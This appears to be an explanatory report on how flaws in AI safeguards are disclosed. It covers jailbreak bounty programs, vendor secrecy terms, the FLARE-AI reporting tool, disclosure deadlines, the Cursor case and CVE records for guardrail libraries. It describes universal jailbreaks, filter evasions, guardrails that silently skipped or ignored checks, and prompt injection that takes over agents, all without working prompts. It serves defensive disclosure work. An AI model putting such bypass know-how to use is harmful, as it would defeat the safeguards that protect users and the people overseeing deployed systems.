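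Anthropic says it is working on a broader fix for flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for commands. It still welcomes reports of these flaws but will probably close them as duplicates, and it pays only for the first report of a flaw. A single redesign may well be better than dozens of small patches, but finders can't check that it will fix a particular flaw, and they have less reason to look for more flaws in the meantime.

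The other term concerns a mode in which Claude Code accepts its own file edits automatically. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible if other software later runs the edited files. This resembles the CVE rule on well-documented changes by an authorized user. Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. That could help when a control was not applied because users misunderstood a setting, since a clearer warning may be the remedy.

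OpenAI has two public bounties. Its security bounty now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026). In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of an attacker's text taking over a user's agent and making it do something harmful or leak private information. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the harm is plausible and material. Staff can move a report between the two programs, so a finder who chooses the wrong one should not lose much. The safety program pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with recommended remedies, according to SecurityWeek.

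OpenAI's safety program accepts a report of an attack that takes over an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule helps staff confirm reports, but it's a poor measure of danger, because an attacker whose method works one time in five can try again. Jailbreaks are out of scope here too. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. An evasion with an identifiable cause, such as a filter that ignores part of its input, might meet that condition.

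### Programs for jailbreaks

A finder with a serious evasion therefore has to look for a program that accepts jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that the available programs are inadequate. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers before release. They write that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs, that those who accept them demand indefinite secrecy, and that developers grade the severity of reports in private.

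They say Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks. Google's bounty for AI products is otherwise fairly broad. According to *FLARE-AI*, Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, accepts three of them, and sends reports of forbidden content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools inside Google's product. They could mark an answer as unsafe or submit a legal complaint, but neither tool let them describe how they had obtained the answer or promised any action. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

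Piao and colleagues nevertheless count Google and Meta among the companies that most actively encourage reports of AI flaws. Both accounts can be right, because a company can welcome reports of data leaks from its AI products and still refuse reports of jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biological risks into a permanent private program and doubled the main reward to $50,000. The reward is for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In the version launched in April, the winner had to get answers to all five biosafety questions with one prompt, in a new chat, without setting off moderation. A winning entry would therefore have shown a failure in the filtering as well as in the model. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty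 Program* covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Anthropic runs an open program, and a closed one for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The closed program grew out of an invitation-only bounty that Anthropic expanded in 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks against a safety system it had not yet released. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule that forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's express consent.

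The open program accepts cyber jailbreaks against the model Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected vendors. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened the cyber program after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to Fable 5. That may be part of the explanation, but the subject matter also differs. Security specialists are used to publishing flaws, and defenders can use what they learn to patch their systems, whereas nobody can patch the human body against a newly published weapon recipe. This is a good reason to keep prompts and answers secret, but a much weaker one to stop a researcher from ever saying that a flaw existed and that the company fixed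 it.

### The vendors' reasons and the proposed remedies

Google has said that disclosure programs are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing a jailbreak takes long-term work across several disciplines. It has also said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully mitigating jailbreaks may not be feasible. OpenAI has similarly argued that jailbreaks are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

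The two sides are partly talking about different things, the model and the filter around it. Nobody knows how to make a model refuse every harmful request, so Google is right that the general problem needs long research. But a company can update the filter much sooner, and a report of a working evasion helps with that even if other evasions remain. The point about the user's own session is weak for the most dangerous cases, where the user is the attacker and the victims are other people.

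The vendors' best argument for secrecy is that publishing a working bypass would let others use it before the vendor fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy that continues after the fix. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder waits a few months before publishing and may privately warn other affected companies during that time. Under the jailbreak agreements, it isn't clear whether a finder may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with its product.

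Barton-Cooper and Gleave somewhat overstate the lack of alternatives when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak. Anthropic's public terms give an email address for jailbreaks and do not require a non-disclosure agreement to use it, and the survey in *FLARE-AI* lists an OpenAI form for safety incidents. Neither route comes with a firm commitment to respond to such a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have had to contact people they know inside the companies to get attention, which most finders can't do.

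They also suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps developers silent, because a record of a known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence. This is plausible, but an outsider couldn't tell whether a developer was silent for that reason or because its team was understaffed.

Critics of private grading object to a conflict of interest. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Anthropic has partly addressed this for cyber jailbreaks by publishing a draft severity scale that lets reviewers raise the calculated score but not lower it. However, Anthropic's staff still do the grading in its own program.

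Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make now:

1. Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could tell governments and other affected developers.
2. Publish the grading rules in enough detail for an expert to apply them, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
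3. Keep reporting programs open all year and for many kinds of harm.
4. Share jailbreak data and remedies regularly with other developers.

The longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, grade them by one standard, warn every affected developer at the same time, and arrange publication and developer-funded rewards. A central collection of unrepaired bypasses could attract thieves, a risk that *FLARE-AI* also acknowledges for centralized flaw reports. But under the existing arrangement, a bypass that works on four companies' models may be reported to only one of them.

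### What the British agencies recommend

The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly wrote *From bugs to bypasses*, published in September 2025, which gives advice on this kind of program and considers how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to AI safeguards. It builds on the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a general guide for organizations new to the practice. Professional Security reports that it also draws on AISI's experience of evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

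Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists three principles for disclosure programs. The program should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

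The agencies also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that a developer without sound basic security may handle them badly. They do not think that merely having a program makes a model safer.

OpenAI's biology challenge follows the first principle well, because its five fixed questions leave little doubt about what counts as a win. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, Google's in-product buttons follow the third poorly. The principles don't settle the dispute over secrecy, because the agencies left open how public such programs should be. They also left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is used, and how companies should cooperate on an attack that works against several of them.

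### Outside coordinators and FLARE-AI

When a vendor has no reporting channel or does not answer, or when a flaw affects several vendors, the finder can go to an outside coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988. It takes reports about any company's product, contacts the vendors, arranges a period of secrecy and publishes an advisory. A finder can stay anonymous. CERT/CC does not pay finders, but no single vendor can block publication forever. Its form is for vulnerabilities, so implementation flaws fit it most easily, though CERT/CC sometimes handles evasions, as it did in the Cylance case.

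Reporting the same flaw to several organizations is tedious. *FLARE-AI* compares 12 reporting systems and finds that their forms range from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the systems allow anonymous reports, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The paper's team, which includes two members of CERT, built an open-source tool, also called FLARE-AI, that lets a finder describe a flaw once and send the report to many recipients.

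The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Someone reporting a filter evasion that had not yet hurt anyone would answer no, yes and no, and would then see questions about possible attackers but not about an actual incident. Only six fields are compulsory, but a finder can complete up to 30. Once the finder names the affected product, the tool shows links to the relevant policies and suggests recipients.

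The tool then produces a file that other software can read. The finder can download it and send it privately, in which case the tool keeps no copy on a server. Alternatively, the finder can choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, databases and coordinators, and the tool sends them the report through their software interfaces or official email addresses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that submissions go directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, where staff can contact the vendors as usual.

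There is little evidence yet on how well FLARE-AI works. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had previously found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and the team fixed both. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. A better form could reasonably lead to more reports, but the speed of repairs depends mostly on the developers who receive them.

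### Legal protection for testers

Testing someone else's system can break its terms of use or computer crime laws, even if the tester means well. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbor in 67% of the policies that mention AI but in only 18% of the others.

The promise often has limits. Anthropic decides for itself whether a tester acted in good faith, and it withdraws the protection from anyone who makes threats or demands payment as a condition of disclosure. A vendor also can't promise that a prosecutor or another company won't act against the tester. This matters for agents, which often connect to other companies' services. OpenAI requires its testers to obey those companies' terms.

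Safe harbor protection is least certain for jailbreaks. Attempts to get harmful answers usually violate the developer's usage policy, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a safe harbor may not clearly apply to jailbreaks if the security program excludes them. Anthropic's terms have this problem. They invite emails about jailbreaks, but they promise protection for research on "vulnerabilities" under a policy that excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the promise to anyone who emails the jailbreak address.

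No safe harbor covers child sexual abuse material, real or AI-generated, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI stops its normal process in such cases and directs the user to the appropriate authorities. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, included guidance on such material in its form.

Someone who tests an open-source guardrail library on their own computer with invented data faces much less legal risk, because they are not accessing anyone else's system and the license normally allows them to run and examine the code.

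### What a usable report contains

Anthropic asks for the type and severity of the flaw, its location, a summary, technical details, steps to reproduce it, evidence, possible impact and any suggested remedy, with one flaw per report. A report on a safety tool needs some further details, because the recipient has to establish both that a protection failed and which part of it failed:

- **The exact setup.** For an installed tool, this means the version and the settings, including which checks were on. For a hosted filter, the finder should give the date and time, the model, and whether the request went through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* reports that developers need such details but that most forms ask only for the model's name.
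- **The promise.** The finder should quote the documentation or policy that the tool failed to follow. Without it, the vendor can reply that the behavior was intended.
- **The point of failure.** Liao's two measurements are useful here: whether the check received the content, and whether the system acted on the verdict. Someone outside a hosted service often can't find out, and should say so.
- **The success rate.** "It worked in 14 of 20 attempts" is far more useful than "it works". For an evasion, the finder should also say how varied the requests were.
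- **The harm.** The report should explain who could do what as a result, such as read a customer's files or reach a blocked website.
- **Who else knows.** The vendor needs to know whether other products are affected, which companies the finder has told, and whether any details are public or soon will be. Of the forms in the FLARE-AI survey, only those of CERT/CC and Google ask about publication.

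The evidence should be as harmless as possible. To show that a check never ran, a finder can use a harmless marker, as Liao did. If a finder can't demonstrate an evasion without a real harmful answer, they should redact the dangerous parts and ask the vendor for a secure way to send them.

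## Setting deadlines and handling vendors that do not fix

A finder who reports a flaw has to decide how long to keep it secret. Many security researchers state a date in their first message and publish on that date whether or not the vendor has released a fix. Without a date, the vendor can ignore the flaw for as long as the finder stays quiet.

### Why researchers set deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline because letting vendors choose when to publish had worked badly. Its researchers had done that for more than a decade, and according to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of the team's reports. Google's name probably helps, so an unknown researcher shouldn't expect the same response.

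A long deadline is risky for users, because an attacker may find the same flaw while users are unaware of it. Google (2010) argued for a 60-day limit on critical flaws for this reason. It thought that after 60 days users were better off knowing enough to switch off a service or restrict access to it. Google later moved to a 90-day limit.

A short deadline may lead the vendor to release a rushed, incomplete fix, or it may pass with no fix at all. A rushed change to a guardrail may also block so many harmless requests that customers turn the guardrail off. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) reports two other concerns that vendors raised with Project Zero. A vendor may fix a flaw that has a deadline before a more serious flaw that doesn't, and a vendor that can't meet a deadline may not try.

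### Anthropic's policy and the 90-day convention

A 90-day deadline became a common standard, and Anthropic still uses it for flaws it finds in other people's software. In November 2026, Anthropic and Project Zero both announced that they would shorten the deadline.

Anthropic's new timelines apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test. The main rules are:

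- Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of high or critical severity, and after 45 days otherwise. If a patch comes out sooner, it can publish then.
- A vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible extension of 7 more.
- If the vendor doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It then publishes when the normal window ends.
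- Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
- If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view, unless it has credible evidence of attacks.

Anthropic can also adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex. Suppose it reports a high-severity flaw on January 4 and the vendor doesn't reply. Anthropic would take the flaw to a coordinator around January 19 and publish on February 3. If the vendor replied and needed more time, publication could move to February 17.

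Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. AI models make it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, and they can help to write the repair. Project Zero gives similar reasons but has chosen different rules:

| | Anthropic, reports before 2027 | Anthropic, reports from January 1, 2027 | Project Zero, since November 13, 2026 |
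|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 30 days (high or critical) or 45 days (others) | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Full details | 45 days after a patch | 30 days after a patch | On the deadline, whenever the patch came out |

Under Project Zero's previous *90+30 policy*, if a vendor patched a flaw on day 83, Project Zero published the details on day 113. Under the new rules, it publishes them on day 90, which gives users a week to update. But if a vendor patches a flaw on day 10, the details now stay secret longer than before, unless the vendor asks Project Zero to publish early.

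The two organizations also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because a minor flaw is just as easy for attackers to find as a serious one. Under Anthropic's rules, a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Project Zero's single deadline seems better suited to guardrail libraries, since the harm from a failed check depends on what each customer uses the check for, which the maintainer often can't know.

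The 30-day rule does not apply to people who report flaws in Anthropic's own systems, who still have to wait for its written notice.

### More reports than repairs

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 5,087 flaws that it had reported to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports. As far as Anthropic knew, they had patched 629 of the flaws, or about one in eight.

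That fraction makes the maintainers look slower than they are. Some of the reports were only days old, and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check, so some of those are probably false alarms. But some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline. Anthropic had not published them and has now given their maintainers another 30 days.

A second backlog forms before the reports go out. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers by this route, partly because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report more. The deadline starts when a flaw is reported, so thousands of probably real flaws have no deadline.

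For each report, the maintainer has to check the claim, write a patch, work out which versions have the flaw, write an advisory and keep the finder informed. On the blog daniel.haxx.se, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, describes spending almost every day on this work and the "mental toll" of a list that keeps growing. To help, Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can and agrees on a pace before sending one project many reports. For a guardrail library with two volunteers, thirty days is a reasonable deadline for one flaw that comes with a tested patch, but not for forty flaws that arrive together.

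Setting a deadline doesn't provide the people needed to make the repairs. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the abstract of an article in which Melissa Hathaway calls for large-scale coordinated patching and investment in automated repair.

### The 72-hour rule and small projects

Under the 72-hour rule in the CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies, a small project that is not a CNA may have only three days to decide who will write the public record of its flaw. The pilot runs for an initial six months.

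The project may still have weeks to repair the flaw. The CVE Program requires the AI company that found the flaw to notify the project before publishing, tell it that it may choose its own CNA, and minimize users' exposure to unpatched flaws. A company with a 30-day disclosure policy would therefore normally delay publishing the CVE record. But the pilot guarantees no minimum time for repair, so the time available depends on the company's policy.

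Three days is not long for volunteers. If the notice arrives on a Friday evening, the time runs out on Monday evening. The simplest precaution is to name a CNA in the project's security policy, because the AI company must then try to work with that CNA first. A project on GitHub can name GitHub.

A sandbox project should also state which setups it supports. Participating companies should not assign an identifier for a flaw that matters only in an unsupported setup. Projects with many users have particular reason to prepare, because the CVE Program recommends testing products that have no CNA of their own or whose makers don't respond to reports.

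### What changes for safety tools

Many guardrail libraries are open source, so a fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Project Zero considers a public code patch usually equivalent to disclosure, even if the maintainers don't label it as a security fix. Silvanovich goes further and treats a flaw as exploitable from the moment the patch appears.

Users can't install a fix as soon as the code changes. The changed code may be public days before the new version, and a customer who gets the library through a reseller such as Red Hat may wait longer. Maintainers should therefore prepare the fix in private and publish the code, the new version and the advisory together. Anthropic's 30-day delay on technical details probably protects users less with open-source code than with a closed product, because an attacker can read the change. Maintainers should not delay the advisory, because without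 it users have no reason to hurry.

A provider can change a hosted filter for every customer at once, so there is little reason for secrecy once the repair is complete. But it is hard for a finder to tell when it is complete. If the filter blocks the original test when the finder repeats it, the provider may have fixed the underlying problem or blocked only that prompt. Project Zero has had the same trouble with code that vendors don't ship to users, and Silvanovich describes going back and forth with vendors over whether a flaw was fixed. The team will still track repairs, but publication no longer depends on them. A fixed publication date would avoid the same argument about filters.

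Some evasions can't be completely fixed, so a finder who agrees to stay silent until the filter catches everything will never be free to publish. Project Zero treats a vendor's refusal to fix a flaw as permission to publish, because a flaw that the vendor doesn't consider a security problem needs no secrecy. This works well for a coding error that a vendor has wrongly dismissed, but badly for an evasion that produces weapons instructions, which are dangerous whatever the vendor thinks of the report. In that case it would be better to set a deadline for a first mitigation and then publish only a general description, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

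Researchers can also announce a report without describing the flaw. Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which Project Zero named the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting. Users then know that something is wrong and when they will hear more. Project Zero reasoned that such a notice doesn't help attackers much, because all complex software has flaws. This reasoning applies less to a small sandbox with a single job, because an attacker can infer fairly precisely from the notice where to look.

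### The Cursor case

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard disclosed an unfixed flaw in Cursor, an AI coding tool. On Windows, opening a malicious project could run an attacker's code without the user's approval. Cursor is not a safety tool, but the flaw broke the kind of boundary that sandboxes and permission rules are meant to enforce.

Mindgard found the flaw on December 15, 2025, according to its *Cursor 0day*. The firm wrote to Cursor's published security address the same day, got no confirmation, and eventually asked in public for a contact. Cursor's security chief then said that an automation failure had kept the report out of the normal process at HackerOne, and invited Mindgard to submit it to Cursor's private bounty program. The report was closed as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor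 had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April but got no answer, according to It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*.

Mindgard published the full details on July 14, 2026, 211 days after its first report, along with advice on temporary protection. A Cursor spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the company was addressing the problem.

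In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor said it considered the flaw outside the scope of its bounty because customers decide which projects to open. It pointed to Workspace Trust, a setting that opens untrusted projects in a restricted mode, and admitted that it had not replied to Mindgard in time. Mindgard replied in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that a vendor may limit what it pays for, but that this doesn't settle whether customers are safe. It added that Workspace Trust is off by default and that the restricted mode disables Cursor's AI features.

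Ofonagoro (2026) wrote in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* that Cursor had patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard published its article. In that article, Mindgard wrote that the latest version it had tested was still vulnerable. Both accounts can be right if Cursor released the patch after Mindgard's last test.

Customers also could not tell whether the flaw had been fixed. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a user posting as NIEREIN on Cursor's forum wrote that their security team had paused the use of Cursor and that they could find no official confirmation of the fix. The user cited press reports in which a Cursor spokesperson said the flaw was fixed on July 13.

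Cursor has since fixed the flaw. It updated its statement in August and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. In a forum reply, it confirmed that it had changed the faulty behavior itself and promised to work on how it communicates such problems.

VulnCheck, not Cursor, published the CVE Program's record of the flaw, *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE* (2026), on July 17. As of July 28, the record listed only version 3.2.16 as affected and named no fixed version, although Mindgard says the flaw persisted through nearly 200 releases. An update tool that relied on this record would miss most of the vulnerable copies.

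### Whether to publish an unfixed flaw

Other researchers have published flaws in AI coding tools before every vendor had a fix. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covered eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched at the time. In October, Zorz's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reported flaws in two tools that had no patch yet.

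The main argument for publishing is that users can protect themselves only from flaws they know about. Mindgard's readers could open unfamiliar projects on an isolated machine, which few would have thought of doing otherwise. Publicity also puts pressure on the vendor. Cursor had made no visible progress for months, and the repair came within a few weeks of publication. The timing doesn't prove that publicity caused the repair, particularly if the first patch came out on July 13, but it's hard to believe it made no difference.

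The main argument against publishing an unfixed flaw is that attackers can read about it too. Project Zero answers that the flaw is of little use to them, because they usually need several other flaws and a lot of extra work to turn it into a real attack. This answer doesn't fit the Cursor flaw, which Mindgard called simple, and Project Zero concedes that some attackers wait for this kind of flaw. But attackers can also easily find a simple flaw themselves, so Mindgard's silence was protecting users less and less.

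Mindgard was probably right to publish after seven months without a fix, but it may not have needed to publish everything at once. It could have warned users first and withheld the method for a week or two. But a vendor can easily dismiss a vague warning, and some of Mindgard's more specific advice to companies would have revealed the method.

A firm deadline at the start would have made the choice easier. A 90-day deadline would have ended on March 15. Under Anthropic's new timelines, a coordinator would have been involved by December 30 and publication would have followed around January 14, six months earlier than it did. Cursor can work at that speed, since *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a different flaw that Cursor fixed in three days, although it closed that report as "informative" too.

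## Advisories for guardrail libraries

Few open-source guardrail libraries have public advisories, and nearly all of those advisories describe ways an attacker could use the library to break into someone's computer. Advisories about a guardrail failing to block something are much harder to find, although such failures do happen.

The main libraries are Guardrails AI, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, LLM Guard and Meta's LlamaFirewall. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes an application's requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Google. It can run other companies' guardrails on those requests, so one flaw in LiteLLM can affect several guardrails. The table includes only the LiteLLM advisories that concern guardrails.

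| Tool | Identifier | What could happen | Affected versions | Fixed in | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | CVE-2024-6961 | A malicious file leaks the user's own files | Before 0.5.0 | 0.5.0 | July 21, 2024 |
| Guardrails AI | CVE-2024-45858 | A malicious file runs an attacker's code | 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 | 0.5.10 | September 18, 2024 |
| Guardrails AI | CVE-2026-31233 | A malicious add-on runs code during installation | Up to 0.6.7 | None listed | May 12, 2026 |
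| Guardrails AI | CVE-2026-45758 | The release itself contains malware | 0.10.1 | 0.10.2 | May 12, 2026 (advisory); June 5 (CVE record) |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-40217 | Code escapes the sandbox for custom guardrails | From 1.81.8 | 1.83.10 or 1.83.11 | April 9, 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-59821 | Custom guardrail code runs without safety checks | Before 1.82.0 | 1.82.0 | July 8, 2026 |
| NeMo Guardrails | None found | | | | |
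| LLM Guard | None found | | | | |
| LlamaFirewall | None found | | | | |

The oldest entry, GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024), lists upgrading to 0.5.0 as the remedy. For the add-on flaw, neither GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) nor OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026) lists a solution. Both end the affected range at version 0.6.7, although Guardrails AI had already reached 0.10.0 by then. An update tool will therefore stop warning a developer who moves to 0.6.8, even though neither entry identifies that version as a fix. The maintainers may have fixed the flaw, or the finder may not have tested anything newer than 0.6.7.

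### Ways in and failures to block

All four Guardrails AI records describe how an attacker could use the library to get access to the user's machine, not harmful text that the library should have stopped.

LiteLLM's records are similar. DepScope, which collects known bugs in software packages, listed 58 entries for LiteLLM in August 2026, many of them duplicates. They cover problems such as stolen passwords, unauthorized administrator access and malware, and none describes a request that skipped a guardrail. Even the two flaws in the table are about an attacker running code, through a feature that lets administrators write their own checks.

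LiteLLM's guardrails sometimes skip requests. The release notes for *v1.90.4* describe an update that "restores text guardrail coverage" on one of the interfaces through which applications send requests. The fix applied to eight guardrails, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and a detector for secrets such as passwords. The notes cite no CVE or advisory and don't list the affected versions, so developers can't tell from them how long requests went unchecked.

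Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) links to five public bug reports about LiteLLM's guardrails. In one, guardrails that a user had set up in the graphical interface never ran. In another, LiteLLM skipped the output checks on requests that it passed straight through to a provider. In a third, the guardrail ran but LiteLLM ignored the result, which resembles the NeMo Guardrails case that Liao reproduced. Theory Delta tested only three of the 16 claims on its page and took the rest from users' reports. LiteLLM may have fixed some of the faults since March.

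A serious guardrail flaw can also get a good public notice without a CVE. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how logging guardrail results could expose passwords and keys to anyone with access to the logs. LiteLLM rated the flaw high severity and told users to upgrade to version 1.82.3, check their logs and replace exposed credentials. Although the flaw is a plain loss of confidentiality, the report mentions no CVE and DepScope's list has no entry for it.

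Incentives probably explain part of the pattern. LiteLLM's bug bounty pays for supply chain attacks and for access to the gateway without a login, according to its security blog. A researcher who finds that a guardrail skips some requests would earn nothing. A customer is most likely to notice the problem and will probably report it as an ordinary bug in the public issue tracker, where nobody may think to request a vulnerability identifier.

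The CVE system allows records for missed detections, and picklescan has dozens of them. The gap that LiteLLM closed in 1.90.4 would have been a good candidate for one because it was a coding defect, and a company that used the secrets detector to keep passwords from a model provider would have lost that protection.

### Libraries without advisories

NeMo Guardrails, LLM Guard and LlamaFirewall appear to have no public advisories, though NeMo Guardrails has a private one. Safety's *PyPi* (2024), from a company that maintains its own vulnerability database, has an entry from January 2024 with no CVE, and only account holders can read most of it. Searching a public database for "NeMo" can also mislead, because NVIDIA has another product called NeMo Framework. A developer in a hurry could easily mistake an advisory for that product, such as OSV's *GHSA-9379-mwvr-7wxx* (2026), for one about the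 guardrails.

An empty advisory record means that nobody has published a flaw under that package's name, which is weak evidence that the package has no flaws. The maintainers of NeMo Guardrails repaired the defect that Liao reproduced, but no public advisory for it is easy to find. PyPI Stats shows "No known vulnerabilities" for version 0.3.16 of LLM Guard, which is accurate but could mean that nobody has looked for any.

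Cyber Security News reported that engineers at the online retailer Trendyol got about half of 100 test attacks past LlamaFirewall. They told Meta on May 5, 2025, and Meta had closed the report as "informative" by June 3, without a reward. These were evasions, so Meta could reasonably decline to issue a CVE. Still, a company relying on LlamaFirewall would want to know that it missed about half of a set of deliberate attacks, and the company would not learn this from a vulnerability database.

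Guardrails AI has four records and LLM Guard has none, but security researchers may have given Guardrails AI more attention, so the difference doesn't show that LLM Guard is safer.

### One record, field by field

GCVE (2024) shows the original record of CVE-2024-45858, the malicious-file flaw in Guardrails AI, together with information that other organizations added later. The main fields are:

- Assigner and dates: HiddenLayer reserved the number on September 10, 2024, and published the record on September 18.
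- Description: the flaw exists in versions "0.2.9 up to 0.5.10". A reader can't tell from this whether 0.5.10 is safe.
- Affected versions: HiddenLayer's machine-readable field is more precise and ends just below 0.5.10. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added a second field that includes 0.5.10.
- Weakness type: CWE-95, in which a program treats outside input as code and runs it.
- Severity: 7.8 out of 10, based on HiddenLayer's view that the attack is local.
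- Urgency: CISA recorded that a demonstration of the attack exists, that attackers can't automate it, and that a successful attack gives total control.
- Likelihood of attack: 0.4% in October 2026. This comes from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days.
- Reference: a link to HiddenLayer's advisory.
- NIST's status: "Deferred", which means that NIST has put off its own analysis.

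An attack on this flaw would do great damage, but few attackers are likely to try it, partly because the victim has to load the file. A company that never loads such files from outsiders could safely upgrade on its normal schedule.

The linked advisory, HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), differs from both version fields. It lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, but its timeline puts the fix in 0.5.10. Perhaps 0.5.0 was the newest version when HiddenLayer examined the library, or someone left out a digit.

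That timeline also shows that the repair started slowly. HiddenLayer first contacted the project's administrators on July 8, 2024, and the project gave it an email address for the report on July 16. The next contact in the timeline is a final warning on September 6. The project released a fix 11 days later, and HiddenLayer published the day after that.

### What the disagreements meant for update tools

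The two wrong ranges cause opposite errors. Someone running version 0.5.4 who read only HiddenLayer's advisory would wrongly think they were safe. Someone running 0.5.10 would get a false alarm from a tool that used CISA's range. Enginsight's vulnerability tracker does use that range and marks 0.5.10 as affected.

Most developers who relied on a scanning tool probably saw the correct fixed version. OSV shows that GitHub published its own entry within half an hour of the CVE record and listed 0.5.10 as the fix. Snyk (2024), a security company that checks software for vulnerable packages, listed the flaw a day later and also recommended 0.5.10.

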